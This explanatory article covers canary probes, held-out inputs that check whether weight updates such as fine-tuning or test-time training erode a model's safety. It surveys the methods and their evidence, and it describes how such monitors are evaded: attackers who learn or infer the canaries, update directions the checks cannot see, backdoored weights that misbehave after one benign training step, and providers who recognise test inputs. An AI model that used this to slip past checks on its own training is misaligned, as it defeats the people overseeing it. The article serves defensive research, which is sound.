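# Canary probes as checks on weight updates, and the harmful directions they miss

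## What is a canary probe for weight updates?

A canary probe is a small test for damage to a machine-learning model. A developer picks an input, keeps it out of the training data, and reads a number from the model on that input, such as the probability it gives to a certain text or whether it refuses a request. The developer then checks how a proposed change to the model moves that number, or is likely to move it, before deciding whether to keep the change. The probe consists of the input, called the canary input, and its number. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried underground because gas affected the birds before it affected the miners.

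Researchers working on fine-tuning, deployment and model security have built versions of the same check under several names, and "canary probe" is not a settled term.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes, and there are often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights using a loss function, which measures how badly the model predicts each training text. The loss for each token is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.

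The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step changes every weight by a small amount opposite in sign to its entry. An update is the total change in the weights after one step or many thousands. It is written Δ = θ′ − θ, where θ is the weights before the update and θ′ is the weights after, and it is called a candidate update until someone accepts it.

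Suppose an assistant refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and a company then fine-tunes it (trains it a bit further) on the company's customer-service transcripts. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes this situation with two losses, one on those transcripts and one on the examples that originally taught the model to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the first, and the second often rises substantially as a side effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even benign, commonly used datasets weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious ones do.

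### Where updates come from

Fine-tuning services are the most familiar source of weight updates. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing while the model serves users, in response to what those users type, accept or reject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, though according to the essay, continual learning at scale has not reached the most capable models.

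Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while the model is in use, on the inputs it receives. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the system takes a handful of gradient steps on the user's query or a few related examples, answers with the adjusted weights, and then discards them. A service could also keep the adjusted weights. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that carries its updates from one turn to the next, so each query also trains the model that will answer later ones.

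Many systems adapt without changing their weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) treats editing a system prompt and writing to an external memory as alternatives to weight updates for learning during deployment. These changes are much easier to undo than weight updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The operator can instead restore a saved copy of the old weights, which is easiest when someone catches the problem early.

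### Why an earlier safety evaluation does not carry over

A safety evaluation applies to one particular setting of the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what accumulates around a released model, including a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. After an update, these all describe a different model from the one in use. The paper calls this a loss of certification and ranks it above computing time as the main drawback of learning in deployment. Outside users may not know when to test again, because providers update their models without changing the names, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

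Often, a small change to the weights probably makes only a small change to behaviour, so the old report stays roughly right. But *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers before an update can guarantee this, even with unlimited questions. The proof uses the fact that many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.

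Two models that give the same output for every input can still change by different amounts when trained on the same example. Suppose each model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies its input by w₁w₂. One has weights (1, 1) and the other (10, 0.1), so both multiply by 1. Both are then trained on an example for which the loss falls by one unit for each unit the product rises. The gradient entry for each weight is proportional to the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the model at (1, 1) moves to (1.1, 1.1) and multiplies by 1.21, while the model at (10, 0.1) moves to (10.01, 1.1) and multiplies by about 11.

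Bakman and colleagues replace a pair of layers W₂W₁ with (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁), which computes the same thing, and choose A so that one gradient step on a harmless example produces a forbidden answer fixed in advance. They also trained language models that passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after a single benign step. They built those models to fail, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training causes it.

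The theorem concerns tests run before the update. It doesn't apply to tests of the updated model, at least for the inputs tested, which is the basic reason to check after every update. A full evaluation each time is infeasible when a red-team review takes people days and a service may update its weights on every query, so canary probes serve as a faster substitute. They have to stay out of training because a model that learns from its own tests may learn to pass them, a problem the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises with continuous evaluation. If a system trains on whatever it receives, the developer would need to run the canaries on a copy with learning switched off.

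### The accept-or-reject loop

The check runs as a loop around training:

1. The training process produces a candidate update and stops. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) insists on this freeze, because a candidate that goes on changing is no longer the object that passed the earlier audit.
2. The developer reads the canaries on the old weights, and either reads them again on the new weights or predicts the new readings.
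3. The developer compares the change with a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. The developer accepts the update, rejects it, shrinks it or, if it is already live, rolls it back.

Different systems take different measurements. Antonelli and colleagues keep a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with a target answer, and compare the perplexity of the targets before and after an update. A fall in perplexity means that the harmful answers have become more probable. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, records how far the average refusal rate has dropped since before fine-tuning. It excludes refusals of harmless prompts from that average so that a model that refuses everything does not look safe. *RADE* (2026) proposes a coarser statistic, the share of test requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or refusing.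 Some changes are improvements, so a nonzero share only marks requests for inspection. The statistic also misses changes in the content of an answer when the kind of outcome stays the same.

The developer must also choose which version of the model to compare each update with. If the comparison is only with the previous version, a long series of small losses can accumulate because each one passes the check. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a continually trained model, calls for evidence of what changed relative to the starting checkpoint, which would reveal the accumulated loss.

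Deciding how to respond to the canary readings requires its own rule. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates detecting a concern from having the authority to act on it, and argues that the response should depend on the type and strength of the evidence. The developer can reject an update before it goes live, or shrink it by applying only a fraction of Δ, say a tenth, and reading the canaries again. Rollback restores the weights that the operator saved before the update. The rule can produce a false alarm, where the developer rejects a harmless update, or a miss, where the developer accepts a harmful one.

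### Measured checks and first-order checks

A measured check, which Antonelli and colleagues use, applies the update to a copy of the model, runs the canaries through the copy and compares the readings. This captures the whole effect of the update on those inputs, but it requires running the canaries again for every candidate update.

A first-order check predicts the effect without building the copy. It uses the canary gradient, the vector of rates at which a canary's loss changes as each weight changes. The predicted change in the canary's loss is the inner product of this gradient and Δ, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The prediction treats the loss as linear in the weights, so it differs from the true change by a curvature error, which is small for a small enough update but can be large otherwise. The check also needs a reading with a useful gradient, such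 as a loss. A raw count of refusals has no useful gradient because it changes in whole steps.

A direction of weight change is covered if moving along it changes at least one canary reading to first order. It is uncovered if its inner product with every canary gradient is zero. Along an uncovered direction, a first-order check predicts no change in the canary readings, however much the rest of the model's behaviour changes. A measured check can still detect movement along an uncovered direction, but only if the canary losses curve along that direction.

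### Other canaries and other probes

In software security, a stack canary is a secret value that a compiler places in memory next to a function's return address. An attacker who overflows a nearby buffer to reach the address normally overwrites the canary on the way, and the program halts when it detects the change. A canary probe for weight updates also serves as a sacrificial marker, but it is much easier to bypass, because an update can move the weights in billions of directions, while a simple overflow has to run through the canary.

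In software releases, "canary" means limited exposure to live traffic. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017) describes a system for running trained models in which an operator can load a new version beside the old one and send it a sample of requests for comparison, while the old version continues to answer users. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, put every retrained model through a two-stage canary of this kind before full release. However, removing the canary stage improved the overall result on 11 of their 13 data streams when retraining was penalized no more than a single prediction error. A canary probe differs from a staged release because it tests the model on fixed inputs that the developer chose to reveal particular damage, rather than on whatever requests arrive.

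In research on memorisation, a canary is a secret sequence planted in the training data to test whether the model later reproduces it. A canary probe for weight updates instead uses an input that must stay out of the training data. Wahi similarly distinguishes planted secrets from integrity canaries, such as a test question with a deliberately wrong answer key, where an answer that matches the key suggests that the system has seen it. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, uses the term "canary probes" differently, for probes that insert random tokens into each request to detect injected instructions.

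"Probe" is also ambiguous. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies activation probes that screen users' prompts, unlike canary probes, which check weight updates. These activation probes flag any prompt that scores above a threshold, and they can go wrong when the model is updated. In the paper's worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update. Despite its name, the detector in *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) also uses activations, measuring how far they have shifted after fine-tuning.

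Internal readings and canary scores can give different results. When Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on data with increasing shares of harmful medical advice, the internal readings changed steadily but the model's answers barely changed. When he switched the reasoning off, the answers changed too.

### Four attacker situations

How much a passed check is worth depends on who shaped the update and what they knew. Four situations cover most of the literature:

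- No attacker. Damage is a by-product of ordinary training. In the CodeBot example, users who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate reason, so a model that trains on user satisfaction gradually refuses less.
- A blind attacker, who shapes the training data but does not know the canaries. Parekh assumes someone who mixes harmful examples into an otherwise benign dataset. The detector of Antonelli and colleagues also depends on the attacker not knowing its private questions.
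- A watching attacker, who shapes the training data and also sees which updates the developer accepts or rejects. A customer of a fine-tuning service could be in this position simply by submitting jobs and noting which ones come back refused. Each decision gives away a little about the canaries.
- An informed attacker, who knows the canary inputs and the model's weights, and can therefore compute the canary gradients. Shire and Kim test a close relative of this case against activation probes: their attacker knows the probe, its layer and its threshold, and controls the weights of the update.

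An adaptive attacker is anyone who shapes updates using knowledge of the check or of its past decisions, so the term covers both the watching and the informed attacker. Everyone has the original weights of an open-weight model, so only the secrecy of the canaries keeps a blind attacker from being an informed one.

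## How does a first-order check work?

A first-order check predicts the change in a canary's loss from the inner product of the canary gradient and the update. The prediction can be badly wrong if the developer uses a different update from the one the model receives, or a gradient computed many updates ago.

### The prediction

Write L(θ) for the loss of one canary at weights θ. The developer wants to know L(θ + Δ) − L(θ). Imagine adding the update gradually, a small fraction at a time. At each point along the way, the canary's loss changes at a rate equal to the inner product of Δ with the canary gradient at that point. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives the exact change. A first-order check computes the gradient only once, at the starting weights, and assumes that the rate stays the same from there:

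L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·Δ

Here g is the canary gradient at θ. The right-hand side is the first term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there. The next term is ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For small updates, this term makes up most of the curvature error. Halving an update halves the prediction but cuts the second-derivative term to a quarter, so the prediction gets relatively more accurate as updates shrink. The largest possible error depends on how sharply the loss curves along the path.

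A positive g·Δ means that the canary's loss is expected to rise, which is undesirable if the canary is a refusal the model should keep giving. Antonelli and colleagues use harmful target answers as canaries, so in their case a negative g·Δ is undesirable because it means the loss is expected to fall. The rest of this section assumes canaries whose loss should not rise.

The two small models from the discussion of Bakman and colleagues, with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), give the same answers, but a first-order check can distinguish them because the gradient depends on the weights themselves. Suppose a canary's loss falls by one unit for each unit the product w₁w₂ rises. For the benign training step in that discussion, the check predicts that the loss will change by −0.2 in the first model and −10.001 in the second. The true changes are −0.21 and −10.011.

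### The algorithm and its cost

For k canaries, the check runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each canary's loss at the current weights, and store the vectors g₁, …, gₖ.
2. Let the training process propose an update Δ, and freeze it.
3. Compute the predicted change pᵢ = gᵢ·Δ for every canary.
4. Compare each pᵢ with a threshold τᵢ.
5. If no prediction exceeds its threshold, replace θ with θ + Δ. Otherwise reject the update, shrink it or alter it.
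6. Recompute the gradients after each accepted update, or after a fixed number of them, because the stored ones describe the old weights.

It is easy to calculate how much to shrink an update because the prediction is proportional to the update's size. If the prediction is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, a fifth of the update passes. But training may produce the other four-fifths over the next four steps.

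The inner product takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. A forward pass takes about two per weight for every token, so a measured check on a 100-token canary needs roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic. Computing the gradient takes even more, about as much as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about as much as two. Recomputing gradients after every update therefore takes more arithmetic than measuring the canaries on the new weights, which needs only one forward pass because the old readings are already recorded. The first-order check saves time when many candidate updates start from the same weights, or when slightly out-of-date gradients are good enough.

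The check also uses a lot of memory. For a model with seven billion weights, sixteen canary gradients take up 224 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself. Many fine-tuning methods change only a small part of the model, in which case the developer needs only the matching part of each gradient. Averaging the canaries into one vector also saves memory, but it lets an improvement on one canary hide damage to another.

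### Origins in distributed training

Researchers developed this kind of test in 2018 and 2019 for distributed training, where a central server holds the model and many worker machines compute gradients on their own data and send them to the server. Some workers may be broken or malicious and send arbitrary numbers. Most earlier defences compared the gradients with one another and discarded the outliers, which can fail once bad workers outnumber good ones.

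Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, scored each gradient by its effect on a few examples that the server draws for itself. With x for the weights, u for a worker's gradient, γ for the learning rate (the size of the training step) and f for the average loss on those examples, the score is

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first two terms give the drop in loss if the server takes the step. The last is a penalty on the size of the gradient, with a weight ρ that the developer sets, because a small faulty gradient does less harm and is easier for correct gradients to cancel. The server ranks the workers by score, discards a fixed number from the bottom and averages the rest. It draws its examples only after the gradients have arrived, so a malicious worker can't tailor a gradient to them. In the experiments, four examples were enough to score each gradient. This is a measured check, because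 the server computes the loss at the new weights.

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) replaced the measurement with a first-order prediction. Its workers send gradients whenever they are ready, so the server often has only one gradient in hand and nothing to rank it against. It needs a fixed threshold. Computing the loss afresh for every arrival would also be expensive. The server instead keeps a validation gradient v, computed on data outside the training set, and accepts u if

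γ(v·u) − ρ‖u‖² ≥ −γε

where γ(v·u) is the predicted drop in loss and ε sets how much slack to allow. The penalty now has a second use, because curvature error also grows with the square of the step, so ρ leaves some margin for it.

Before testing u, the server rescales it to the same length as v. The rule then becomes a limit on the angle between them, cos(u, v) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖². Raising ρ makes the test stricter, while raising ε lets more gradients through, including more bad ones. To save computation, the server refreshes v in the background or every k updates, but the paper's convergence bound worsens with the square of the delay.

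That convergence proof doesn't apply to canary probes, which share only the inner-product test with the method it covers. The proof assumes that the validation data resembles the training data, and the test in that method checks whether a gradient helps with the task that every honest worker is already training on. A canary probe checks whether training on one task damages a different behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

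### The checked step must be the applied step

The derivation holds for any Δ in the inner product, so Δ has to be the actual change to the model's weights. Developers rarely apply a raw gradient. They use an optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into steps, and a step can differ from the gradient in direction as well as size.

For example, a model might have two weights, with a canary loss gradient of (1, −3) and a task loss gradient of (4, 1). A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η(4, 1). The predicted change in the canary loss is the dot product of this step with the canary gradient, −η(4 − 3) = −η, which is a small improvement.

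Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this reduces each gradient entry to roughly its sign, so the weights move by about −η(1, 1). The predicted change is now −η(1 − 3) = +2η. The canary gets worse, although the task gradient and the canary gradient have a positive inner product, because Adam has scaled down the update that helped the canary relative to the one that harmed it. The two gradients are nearly perpendicular, so a change in the step's direction can easily flip the sign of the prediction.

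A developer would accept this step after checking the task gradient but could reject it after checking the actual step. Later steps have the same problem, because Adam also carries over an average of past gradients. The safe procedure is to let the optimizer compute the proposed new weights, subtract the old weights and use the difference as Δ. *Zeno++* avoids the mismatch because its server applies the same rescaled gradient that it tests.

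### How well the prediction ranks real harm

The most direct test comes from test-time training. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied language models that write a 1,024-token passage, take a training step on it, and continue writing with the changed weights. To isolate the effect of a single update, they made two copies of the model just before a step. Both copies processed the generated passage, but only one kept the update. They then had both copies predict the same text from a human-written book, and measured harm as the extra loss of the updated copy.

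For each update, Luo and colleagues also computed g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss on the human-written passage and Δ is the step the optimizer produced, including clipping. They did this for 96 updates in each of four settings, using eight books, three random seeds and four positions in the text. The settings covered two models, labelled 125M and 760M, each of which had either kept or discarded its earlier updates on its own writing.

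They compared predicted and measured harm using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the updates in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated:

| Model | Earlier updates kept | Earlier updates discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.704 | 0.794 |
| 760M | 0.632 | 0.751 |

All four confidence intervals exclude zero. As a rough guide, if predicted and measured harm were jointly normal, correlations of this size would order about three in four pairs of updates correctly. The cosine between the two raw gradients, which ignores step size, did about as well in three of the settings. In the 125M model that had kept its earlier updates, its correlation strength was only 0.502, against 0.704 for the first-order prediction.

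These figures are probably close to a best case for a canary, because the gradient comes from the same passage on which Luo and colleagues measured the harm. They point out that it is therefore not a rule for selecting updates. The experiment tests the Taylor approximation, but a real canary also has to represent texts that the developer never checks, which adds another source of error. Rank correlations also don't help much with setting a threshold, since predictions could all be ten times too small and still rank the updates perfectly.

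The same experiment shows why the training loss can't replace the canary. In the 125M model that had kept its earlier updates, an update lowered the loss on the passage it was trained on by an average of 0.035 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), but raised the loss on the human-written passage by 0.038.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same Taylor step to estimate how much each fine-tuning example will weaken a model's safety. They train one copy of a model on harmful data and give another copy extra safety training. The resulting weight changes serve as a danger direction and a safety direction. They then compare the one-step update that a single example would cause with both directions.

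The inner product has a meaning because the example's update is −η times the gradient of its own loss. Write ℓ for that loss, θ_d for the weights of the harmful copy and δ for the one-step update. The Taylor step gives

η[ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ_d)] ≈ δ·(θ_d − θ)

A large inner product therefore suggests that the harmful copy predicts the example better than the original model does. The risk score is the update's cosine with the danger direction minus its cosine with the safety direction, summed over the weight matrices being trained. Unlike in a canary check, the gradient comes from the training example and the fixed reference is a change in weights. The approximation also has to hold over a whole fine-tuning run, so there is little reason to trust the size of the numbers, though perhaps their order can be trusted.

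To test the order, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in two ordinary instruction datasets and drew five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With Qwen3-8B and one of the datasets, the share of harmful answers on a safety benchmark fell from 71% after training on the riskiest group to 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% after training on the others. The share fell at every step in 10 of 12 configurations. The gap between the riskiest and safest groups averaged 50 percentage points, compared with 44 for the best alternative, a reward model that scored the text of each example.

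The scores are sensitive to the weights at which the gradient is computed. Wang and colleagues normally chose the checkpoint where safety responded most strongly to movement along the danger direction, but in three of the 12 configurations they used their third or fourth choice because scores from the first didn't consistently predict the damage. Someone scoring new data couldn't make that correction without first measuring the damage, so 10 out of 12 is likely to be optimistic. Still, scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ordered the groups correctly for versions with 14 and 32 billion weights.

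### Rejecting an update and restoring a snapshot

The simplest response to a bad reading is to discard the update. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026), a preprint without peer review, describes a controller that does this with a measured check. After each proposed step, the controller computes the average loss on a fixed set of 16 held-out examples and subtracts a moving average of the readings it has accepted. If the difference is within a tolerance ε, it accepts the step and saves a snapshot. If not, it restores the last snapshot and leaves the moving average unchanged.

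The snapshot includes the optimizer's internal state as well as the weights. Otherwise, Adam's running averages would still contain the rejected gradient, which would influence later steps.

Or tested the controller on an image classifier and a small character-level language model, multiplying the gradients by 300 for ten steps in the middle of training. Across 20 random seeds, the controller lowered the peak probe loss and training recovered faster. This kind of damage is easy to detect because the loss jumps on almost any input, and the experiment had no attacker. The results are better evidence for the rollback mechanism than for the ability of 16 examples to detect subtle harm.

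Running the probe at every step increases training compute by the ratio of the probe's compute to that of a training step. If the controller runs the probe only every q steps, the average increase is divided by q. In the image experiment, a forward pass on 16 images adds about 4% to the compute of a training step that runs forward and backward on 128.

The controller guarantees only that each accepted reading is at most ε above the moving average, and that average can rise. The proven limit after t steps is the starting loss plus tε, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a rise of up to 10 units over 1,000 steps.

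Luo and colleagues tested a similar rule, called Settlement, on the damage that test-time training causes by itself. Settlement keeps an update only if it doesn't raise the loss on an independent human-written passage. When the models learned from their own writing, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates for the 125M model and 18 of 312 for the 760M model. The final loss was within 0.07 nats of the loss from discarding every such update, while keeping them all raised the loss by 3.18 and 1.26 nats, respectively. When the 125M model learned from human-written text, Settlement accepted 89 of 113 updates, so it doesn't succeed just by rejecting every update.

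Settlement tests each update on top of those it has already accepted. In a variant, Luo and colleagues instead tested 113 updates separately against the same starting weights and then applied them all together. All of them passed, but the combination left the model 1.09 nats worse than a model that had learned nothing. A first-order check on the total might well have missed this too. Its predictions add up, so if the predicted effect of every update is harmless, the predicted effect of the total is too. But the actual loss is curved, so a large sum can do damage that none of its parts would do alone.

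Canaries with rollback have also appeared in a small open-source harness for test-time training, one individual's implementation.

### Removing the harmful component

Rejecting an update also discards whatever useful learning it contained. The developer can instead use projection to remove the part of the update that moves the canaries and keep the rest. With one canary, the corrected update is Δ − g(g·Δ)/‖g‖², which has zero inner product with the canary's gradient g. With several canaries, the developer removes the part of Δ that lies in the span of their gradients, which is the set of all linear combinations of those gradients.

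In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use projection to protect a language model during self-rewarding training, in which the model answers questions, judges its answers and then trains on those judgements. The same weights produce both the answers and the judgements, so training on bad judgements can make later ones even worse. Zhu and colleagues triggered this collapse by changing only the training questions. One attack prioritises questions on which the model judges badly. Another adds short preambles that raise the model's scores without improving its answers.

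Their defence fixes 16 question-and-answer pairs as probes. For each pair, the reading is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives to a positive and a negative verdict. At the start of each training round, the defence computes the 16 gradients and builds a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. It then replaces each training gradient h with

h − αQ(Qᵀh)

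where α sets the strength of the protection. For plain gradient descent, this multiplies the predicted change in every probe reading by 1 − α. Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.5, so the defence halves the predicted changes but doesn't eliminate them.

GPT-5, as an outside judge, scored answer quality on a safety task. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, started at 88.6%. After three rounds under the preamble attack, it scored 66.6% with the defence and 32.1% without it. Across four models and both attacks, the defence raised scores by 2.9 to 34.5 percentage points with the training method held the same. Without an attack, it lowered the three stronger models' scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

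The choice of directions seems to matter, not just the smaller steps. With Qwen-2.5-7B under the question-ordering attack, the defence ended at 81.7%, compared with 66.2% for a random projection matched for size and 79.4% for freezing the judge entirely. Using 16 probes therefore gave a real improvement here, but the attacks did not target the probes, and the defended model in the preamble experiment still lost 22 points.

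*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for the opposite purpose, to stop safety training from damaging general ability. The method computes gradients on small general-purpose datasets covering abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness, refreshes them periodically, and removes the component of each safety gradient that lies in their span. In two-stage safety training, this raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper describes the protection as first-order only, and models can still forget under such constraints.

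The optimizer can undo a projection applied to the gradient. In the two-weight example, projecting the task gradient (4, 1) away from the canary gradient (1, −3) gives (3.9, 1.3), and a plain gradient step then leaves the canary's loss unchanged to first order. But both entries are positive, so Adam's first step is still about −η(1, 1), which raises the canary's loss by 2η. Projecting Adam's finished step instead gives −η(1.2, 0.4), which has no first-order effect on the canary's loss and should lower the task loss by 5.2η.

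A full projection also makes its own canaries useless for a first-order check. Their predicted change is zero for every projected update, even those that do serious damage elsewhere, so the check always passes. The developer needs a measured check or a separate set of canaries to find out whether the projection protects anything beyond the inputs used to build it.

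## How are canary inputs chosen?

The choice depends on what the check has to detect. An auditor checking whether a hosted model is still the one they approved needs inputs on which the model's output shifts after any change in the weights. A developer deciding on an update already knows that the weights will change, and needs inputs on which the output shifts if the update is harmful but not if it is useful.

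Auditors' methods use the same gradients that a first-order check uses, and they also show how an input can be too sensitive to help judge updates.

### Inputs that react to any change

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes test images for a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud provider. The customer can send images and see the answers but can't inspect the weights. Asking for a hash (a short checksum of the weight file) doesn't help, because a dishonest provider could report the old one. So the customer prepares a few images, called Sensitive-Samples, whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the weights. The customer records the original labels and later sends the images to the service.

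Write fᵢ(W, x) for the classifier's i-th output on image x, where W is the set of weights being protected. If someone adds Δ to W, each output changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with Δ. The customer doesn't know Δ, so He and colleagues leave it out and look for the image with the longest gradients:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

Leaving out Δ is justified only on average. If Δ points in a random direction, the expected squared change in the outputs is proportional to S(x). But a large gradient can be perpendicular to a particular Δ, and then the outputs on that image do not change to first order.

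The search starts from an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase S, stopping before the image looks too different from the original.

One image is often not enough, because some of the classifier's neurons output zero on it. A last-layer weight that multiplies a zero doesn't affect the answer, so even a measured check would miss a change to that weight. He et al. therefore generate 100 candidates and select a few greedily, each time adding the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. Someone could still change the last-layer weights attached to the other 800 without changing the classifier's answer on any of the ten images.

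A change is detected when at least one image gets a new label. For a face classifier with a hidden trigger, one image detected the tampering 94.1% of the time and two detected it 99.8% of the time. For a traffic-sign classifier altered to misread stop signs, two selected images detected the change 99.97% of the time, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary photographs. Compression from 32-bit to 8-bit weights was harder to detect. One image detected it half the time, and ten detected it almost always.

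He et al. optimised the images only for last-layer weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, so the customer has to make new images after every update.

Language models add another difficulty. A service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers when nothing has changed. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, search for prompts that maximise

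J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

where H is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about it, and λ is a weight that the developer sets. The first term favours prompts whose entropy changes quickly with the weights, and the second penalises prompts that already produce varied answers. With five such prompts, detection accuracy reached 98.8% against a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

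However, the paper's bound on false alarms is wrong. It caps the chance of seeing anything other than the most likely token at the entropy H divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 the bound is about 7%, but the true chance is 50%. A correct bound is 1 − e^(−H), which also falls as the entropy falls, so the penalty on entropy still makes sense.

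### Inputs near a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which two labels tie. An input near the boundary can switch labels after a very small change in the weights. Some methods search for points where several classes are almost equally likely, while others alter an image until its label flips. *SDBF* (2025) looks for places where the competing scores are nearly equal and also large, which makes the boundary steep. According to its abstract, earlier boundary methods detected tampering clearly better than methods based on gradient length.

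Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts, called Border Inputs, on which two tokens tie for the highest score, and query the model with them at a very low temperature. Temperature controls how random the output is. The service divides each token's score by the temperature before turning scores into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates small differences between scores.

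At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05 relative to the other's, that token appears 99.3% of the time. If that token had already been ahead by 1, the same update would have had no visible effect.

Finding these prompts doesn't require access to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues send each random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. On most of the commercial services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring the prompts cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only output tokens.

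They also prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes arbitrarily good at revealing a small change, provided the change moves the tied scores apart to first order. A random change satisfies this condition with probability one. But for two tied tokens, the exceptions are exactly the directions perpendicular to the gradient of the score gap, which form a space with only one dimension fewer than the weight space. Training updates aren't random draws, so the probability-one result is little evidence that they avoid those exceptions.

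### Sensitive inputs can be recognisable

A dishonest provider that keeps a copy of the original model could use it to answer any test inputs it recognises, and serve everyone else the altered version. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the properties that make inputs sensitive also make them recognisable.

An input's sensitivity is the probability that its label changes under a random alteration of the model. Let s be the average sensitivity of the test inputs minus that of ordinary inputs. If s is positive, the best possible classifier for telling the two groups apart has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + s)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's success rates on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. The bound holds because a provider can look for the difference in how inputs react to altered weights.

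For the five methods in the study, this guaranteed minimum was only 53% to 71%. To see what a provider might achieve in practice, Hoque and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise test inputs, using three model designs and three image datasets. They also made 270 altered models, including backdoored, fine-tuned and compressed ones, to measure how often labels changed. The table shows the results when the provider knows which method the auditor uses. The last column gives how many queries the auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels once the provider starts hiding its tampering.

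| How the auditor chooses inputs | Labels changed by tampering | Inputs flagged as tests | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decision boundaries | 49.4% | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| Points where several classes meet | 45.8% | 99.9% | 96,400 |
| Images altered until the label flips | 29.4% | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| Disagreement with altered models | 20.8% | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| Sensitive-Samples | 13.0% | 99.8% | 151,400 |
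| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 1.2% | 221 |

Every specialised method for choosing canary inputs beats ordinary photographs when the provider is honest, but does at least ten times worse than photographs with this provider.

"Paradox" is a little strong for these results. Sensitive-Samples had the smallest sensitivity advantage, under six percentage points, yet the provider recognised almost all of them. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the signal the provider detects comes from traces of how the inputs were made, which a better method might avoid. Their own attempt to remove the traces cut recognition to 60.5%, but it also removed the sensitivity advantage. Tampering changed the labels of only 7.2% of the successfully modified images, about the same as for ordinary ones.

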